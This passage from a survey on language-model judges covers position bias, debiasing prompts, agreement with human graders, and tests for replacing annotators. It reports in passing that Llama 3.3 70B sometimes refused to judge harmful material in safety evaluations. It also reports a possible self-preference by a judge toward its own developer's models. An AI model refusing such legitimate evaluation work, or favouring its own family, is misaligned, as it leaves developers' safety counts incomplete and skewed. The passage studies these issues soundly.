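The same model also did badly on pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same list of requirements. It chose the same position in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs. Qwen 2.5 14B did this on 32 pairs, and on another 27 it chose the same answer both times, a preference that swapping the order would not have exposed. Both models had passed the test with identical text, so passing that test evidently doesn't rule out that a model responds to superficial differences.

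A judge could pass every test of this kind by always declaring a tie. Usami and colleagues therefore checked whether the judges could still pick the better of two different answers. With a neutral prompt, the two judges in the main study did so 82.4% and 87.3% of the time. With a stricter prompt, the figures fell to 58.8% and 79.4%. The stricter prompt had no measurable benefit on this test, because neither prompt had produced any false preferences between identical answers.

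### When a debiased judge calls real differences ties

Zhao and colleagues found the same drawback in September 2026 when they tried to remove judges' preference for citations using five increasingly strict prompts. The first asked which answer was better, the fourth told the judge to put correctness first, and the fifth required ties under strict rules. The stricter prompts worked as intended on answers with equal content, and the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong.

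The problem appeared on 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct but the explanation with citations left out a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the complete explanation in 91 of the pairs. Under the fourth prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete explanation 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 79.0%, and they called nearly all the other comparisons ties. Under the fifth, those two judges chose it 11% to 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 2%. The fifth prompt is an extreme case because it requires ties, so the fourth prompt's results are a better guide to ordinary practice.

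The reported losses imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude had chosen the complete explanation every time under the first prompt. Citations had not misled them on these pairs, and the stricter prompt only stopped them from detecting a real difference. The bias had mattered when the answers were almost equal. In a separate set of such pairs, GPT-5.5 had chosen the slightly worse answer, which had citations, 50.5% of the time. A developer who tested the stricter prompt only on equal answers and obvious errors would have considered it a success.

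A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss. A model first rewrote each answer without the citation display, as a record of its conclusion, its supporting steps and anything missing. The judge then compared the records. The three commercial judges chose the complete explanation in 97% to 100% of comparisons and never chose the incomplete one. The procedure cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single verdict. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first step does part of the judging because it notes missing support, which may have made the comparison much easier.

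## How do language-model judges compare with human graders?

Much of the case for replacing human graders with a model goes back to a 2023 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Their 58 graders, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

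| MT-Bench comparison | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First question, ties dropped | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up question, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up question, ties dropped | 85% | 82% | 50% |

GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The often-cited figure of over 80% agreement comes from the rows that exclude ties, which leave out about a third of the comparisons. The gaps between the two columns are small enough that they could be due to chance.

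Excluding ties makes a judge that often contradicts itself look more reliable. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with users 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, the figures were 54% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for GPT-4. Agreement also depends on how much the compared models differ in quality. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

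Random human error alone can make a judge agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every pair has a verdict that most people would give, and each person independently gives it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 81% when p is about 0.89. A judge that always gave the common verdict would agree with a person 89% of the time. On these assumptions, to reach 85% agreement, GPT-4 must have given the common verdict in about 94% of cases, more often than a typical person did. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate.

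When a human grader disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning. The graders called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of them had probably missed something, but others could have abandoned a correct vote because the explanation was persuasive.

### Comparisons across many tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison between model judges and human graders beyond chatbot answers to 20 tasks from language research. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, agreement between the two varies greatly across tasks and benchmarks.

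Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, varied the judge instead, starting with 37 models and five prompts and testing them on 534 items in eight categories. Six of the categories, with 416 items, concerned unwanted output such as instructions for crime, personal information or successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). GPT-4o performed best when prompted to reason step by step, with an F1 of 0.96, the highest of any judge.

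That score is high, but it measures agreement with the one person who wrote all the labels, and without a second reader we can't tell how much two people would have differed. The labels were also roughly balanced between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, whereas violations are usually rare in a deployed system. If 1% of outputs were violations, a judge that wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless outputs would still raise about four false alarms for every real violation.

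The study did find a problem specific to safety evaluations. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful material, and content filters blocked so many inputs to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini that Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude both models. If a developer leaves out the missing verdicts, the most harmful outputs are the most likely to go uncounted.

### Medicine, professional work and executive decisions

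Experts often disagree about an output, which lowers the standard that a model judge has to meet. Three evaluations allow a comparison with human graders. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judged whether a model's reply to a health question met a given criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed their verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's. In Sovrano AI's *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts ranked six models' answers to questions about executive decisions in Europe.

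| Evaluation | Human graders | Measure | Two people | Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians, 186 of them in the data analysed | Agreement on whether a criterion is met | 55–75% | 55–75% (GPT-4.1) |
| GDPval | Professionals from 44 occupations | Average closeness of verdicts | 70.8% | 65.7% (based on GPT-5) |
| EuroExec | 47 business experts | Kendall's τ between preference rankings | 0.34 | 0.47 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

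The judge did about as well as a second human grader in medicine, worse in professional work, and better on executive decisions. The measures differ, so the rows can't be compared.

HealthBench reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro F1 averages the F1 for criteria that are met and the F1 for those that aren't, so it doesn't reward leniency. A judge that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, given that physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. The physicians themselves split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. If we treat every case as having two, they agreed 77.5% of the time, while chance alone would produce 65%. That is a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.36. (This raw agreement is above the published range of 55–75%, so HealthBench must have calculated its range differently.)

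Selecting physicians more carefully would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing seven outliers' votes lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the individual case, but this share includes real differences in quality between replies, so not all of it is disagreement between physicians.

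An evaluator could address one cause of the physicians' disagreement. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing facts might therefore help physicians agree, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

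GDPval reports a developer's validation of its own judge, on a test of capability rather than safety. Its tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and graders took over an hour to compare two finished pieces of work. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the expert's. Agreement between a human verdict H and the judge's verdict A is 1 − |H − A|, so a tie earns half credit against either preference. A judge that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%, which makes the actual judge's 65.7% agreement less impressive than it sounds.

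The figure also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the judge could not grade reliably for reasons such as needing internet access. The judge agreed less with people on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, but note that human graders also agree less with each other on strong models' work, so the lower agreement alone doesn't prove self-preference. They still recommend human experts as the main graders and describe the judge as experimental.

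### Why did the EuroExec judge agree with experts so well?

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two EuroExec experts with a τ of 0.34 therefore ordered about 67% of pairs the same way, while the judge and an expert agreed on about 74%. On the other two instruments, the judge also agreed with experts more than experts agreed with each other. With a checklist written for each question, τ was 0.43 between experts and 0.51 between the judge and an expert.

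Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge represents the average expert better than another expert does. They found that the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the experts gave the best model 4.14 and the worst 3.04, a gap of 1.10 points. The judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82. It still ranked all six models in the same order as the experts.

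Arnal and colleagues consider the judge's higher correlation an artifact of this wider spread. That explanation is incomplete, because τ depends only on order and stretching the scores doesn't change it. More likely, the correlation is higher because the judge's rankings are less noisy than one person's. From the average ranks that Arnal and colleagues published, we estimate that a "judge" that read nothing and always put the six models in the same order, from best to worst overall, would have a τ of about 0.4 with an individual expert. It too would agree with an expert more than a second expert does.

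DeepSeek's 0.47 is only modestly better than that. A judge may therefore be good enough to rank models over hundreds of questions but still be a poor guide to which answer is best on a particular question. Only one judge was tested, so others may do better.

### When may a judge replace a human grader?

None of these comparisons includes a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. The idea is to set one person aside and ask whether the judge or that person better matches the rest of the group:

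1. Have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs, and run the judge on them.
2. Exclude one person. For each output, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the excluded person.
3. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's (ρ_judge), and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
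4. Test statistically whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. If so, the judge wins against this person.
5. Repeat with each of the others excluded, and correct for the number of tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the people, it may replace human graders.

Suppose two people pass an output, a third rejects it, and the judge passes it. When the third person is excluded, the judge agrees with both remaining people and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge does better. When one of the first two is excluded, the remaining people disagree, so the judge and the excluded person each match one of them and tie. The judge therefore does better than a person whenever that person departs from the view the others share and the judge does not.

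The allowance ε has a large effect on the result. Suppose the judge does better on 13 of 100 outputs, the person does better on 13, and they tie on the other 74. With ε = 0, there is no evidence that the judge is better. With ε = 0.1, it wins, with a p-value of about 0.03 before correcting for multiple tests. With 1,000 outputs and the same ε, it would win even if it did better on 100 and worse on 150. Passing the test means the judge isn't worse than people by more than the allowance, which is a weaker claim than saying it is better.

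Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed the test on nine of the datasets. That result is somewhat optimistic, because the best of many combinations can pass partly by luck. A developer who searches for a good prompt should run the final test on new outputs.

The test also needs enough labels from each person, which rules out projects where hundreds of crowd workers label a few items each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *AltRA-Test* that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet its requirements. Their version does not depend on who wrote each label. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs, picks, for instance, three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's verdict. It then compares agreement within the groups that include the judge with agreement within the all-human groups.

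The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of graders. The judge passes if replacing a human label with the judge's increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%, with 95% confidence. For example, if the human panels have an alpha of 0.6, the mixed panels can fall to 0.56. In a panel of three, the judge itself can disagree with a person about 15% more than two people disagree with each other, because only two of the three pairs include the judge.

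Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), but this figure is again raised by picking the best prompt after seeing the results. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the dataset, so a developer can't rely on a judge because it passed on other datasets. About 100 outputs were often enough to test a judge on a new task.

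### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A judge scores well on both tests by giving the verdict that people tend to give. But people sometimes disagree because the question has no single right answer. For example, a careful reader may think that "yes" and "no" are both defensible answers to whether a chatbot's reply is condescending.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes two ways to collect verdicts in such cases. Under forced choice, a grader must select one option. With a response set, the grader selects every reasonable option, which may include both "yes" and "no".

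Forcing graders to choose one answer loses information about whether they would also accept the other, and later analysis can't recover it. Suppose seven of ten graders answer "yes" and three answer "no". The three may firmly reject the majority's view, or all ten may consider both answers reasonable, with seven leaning towards "yes". The votes are the same in both cases, but a judge that answers "no" gives a disputed answer in the first and an acceptable one in the second.

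This can lead a developer to choose the worse judge. In the following invented example, 60 of 100 replies have only one reasonable verdict. For the other 40, either verdict is reasonable, but most people choose "no" when they have to pick one.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable verdicts on the 60 clear replies | 54 | 60 |
| Verdicts on the 40 ambiguous replies | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
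| Agreement with the majority's forced choice | 94% | 60% |
| Verdicts that people consider reasonable | 94% | 100% |

Judge A scores much higher than judge B under forced choice, even though A makes six real mistakes and B makes none, only because A tends to answer "no" when in doubt, as people do.

Response sets don't show which judge a developer should use, though. B would label 40 more of the ambiguous replies condescending than A would, which could determine whether a model meets a release threshold. If the count matters, the developer has to define "condescending" more precisely or report the ambiguous replies separately. Graders in a hurry could also tick both options to save effort, which would make every judge appear accurate.

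### How reliable are the human graders?

Human graders sometimes make mistakes even when one verdict is clearly right. Calderon and colleagues mention fatigue and misread guidelines as causes. Fatigue is a realistic concern in EuroExec, where an expert took around five hours to evaluate the six answers to one question. Graders can also respond to style or to a model's identity. The GDPval comparisons were meant to be blind, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself, so some experts may have guessed whose work they were reading.

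Studies sometimes give human graders and model judges different instructions, which makes the correlation between their ratings hard to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate this with SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate judges. The original graders saw five summaries at a time and rated fluency, defined as whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5. Later studies gave judges a scale of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, or asked them to choose between two summaries. One prompt didn't define fluency, and another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

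Chehbouni and colleagues use measurement theory to argue that agreement with human ratings supports a language-model judge only if the human ratings are valid. Such agreement shows convergent validity, meaning that one measure correlates with another measure of the same thing. Researchers can also check whether a judge's scores predict a relevant outcome (predictive validity) and whether its scores for one quality, such as fluency, are free of influence from another, such as relevance (discriminant validity). Judges often lack discriminant validity because they mix up separate criteria.

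The objection matters most when people share a mistake. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs the more polished answer is wrong, and 80% of people choose it anyway. In the other 80 pairs, 90% of people choose the right answer.

| Grader | Agreement with a random person | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 79% | 76% |
| Judge that is always right | 76% | 100% |
| Judge that always falls for polish but is otherwise right | 88% | 80% |

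The perfect judge scores slightly lower on agreement than a person does, and the judge misled by polished writing scores much higher than either. Adding more graders wouldn't correct this, because most of them would choose the wrong answer in those 20 pairs almost every time.

Tests of whether a model can replace human graders have the same problem, because they can't detect an error that the model shares with most people. In simulations with a hidden correct label, Omar and colleagues found that their test was better than earlier ones at accepting judges that made fewer errors than people and rejecting those that made more. But the simulated people made random errors, which mostly cancelled out, unlike errors that most people share.

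### Can a judge be better than the people who grade it?

The table also shows that disagreement among human graders doesn't limit a judge's score when there is an answer key. Against the key, a judge that is always right scores 100% and a typical person scores 76%, however often they agree with each other. Where a program, a calculation or a formal proof can settle correctness, an evaluator can grade the judge and the people against the same key and see which makes fewer mistakes.

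The evidence that language-model judges outperform people is weaker when there is no answer key. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for writing legal briefs, had people rate the scores given by a model judge and by human assessors, from 1 (unacceptable or unfair) to 5 (excellent or fully fair). For summaries of legal arguments, the judge's average rating was 4.6, while individual human assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For completing an argument, the judge averaged 4.9 and the human assessors 3.1 to 4.3. The studies were small and the ratings are themselves human opinions, but they suggest that a low correlation between a judge and individual experts may partly reflect poor scoring by the experts.

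An evaluator can create a partial answer key for open-ended work by inserting known errors into good outputs, as Findeis and colleagues did to test their fact checker. If a judge finds 45 of 50 inserted errors and a typical expert finds 35, the judge is better at finding errors of that kind, even if the two often disagree about which output is better overall. The evaluator should also include unaltered outputs to count false alarms. This test works for errors such as a wrong figure or a missing step, but not for questions of taste, because they have no known errors to insert.
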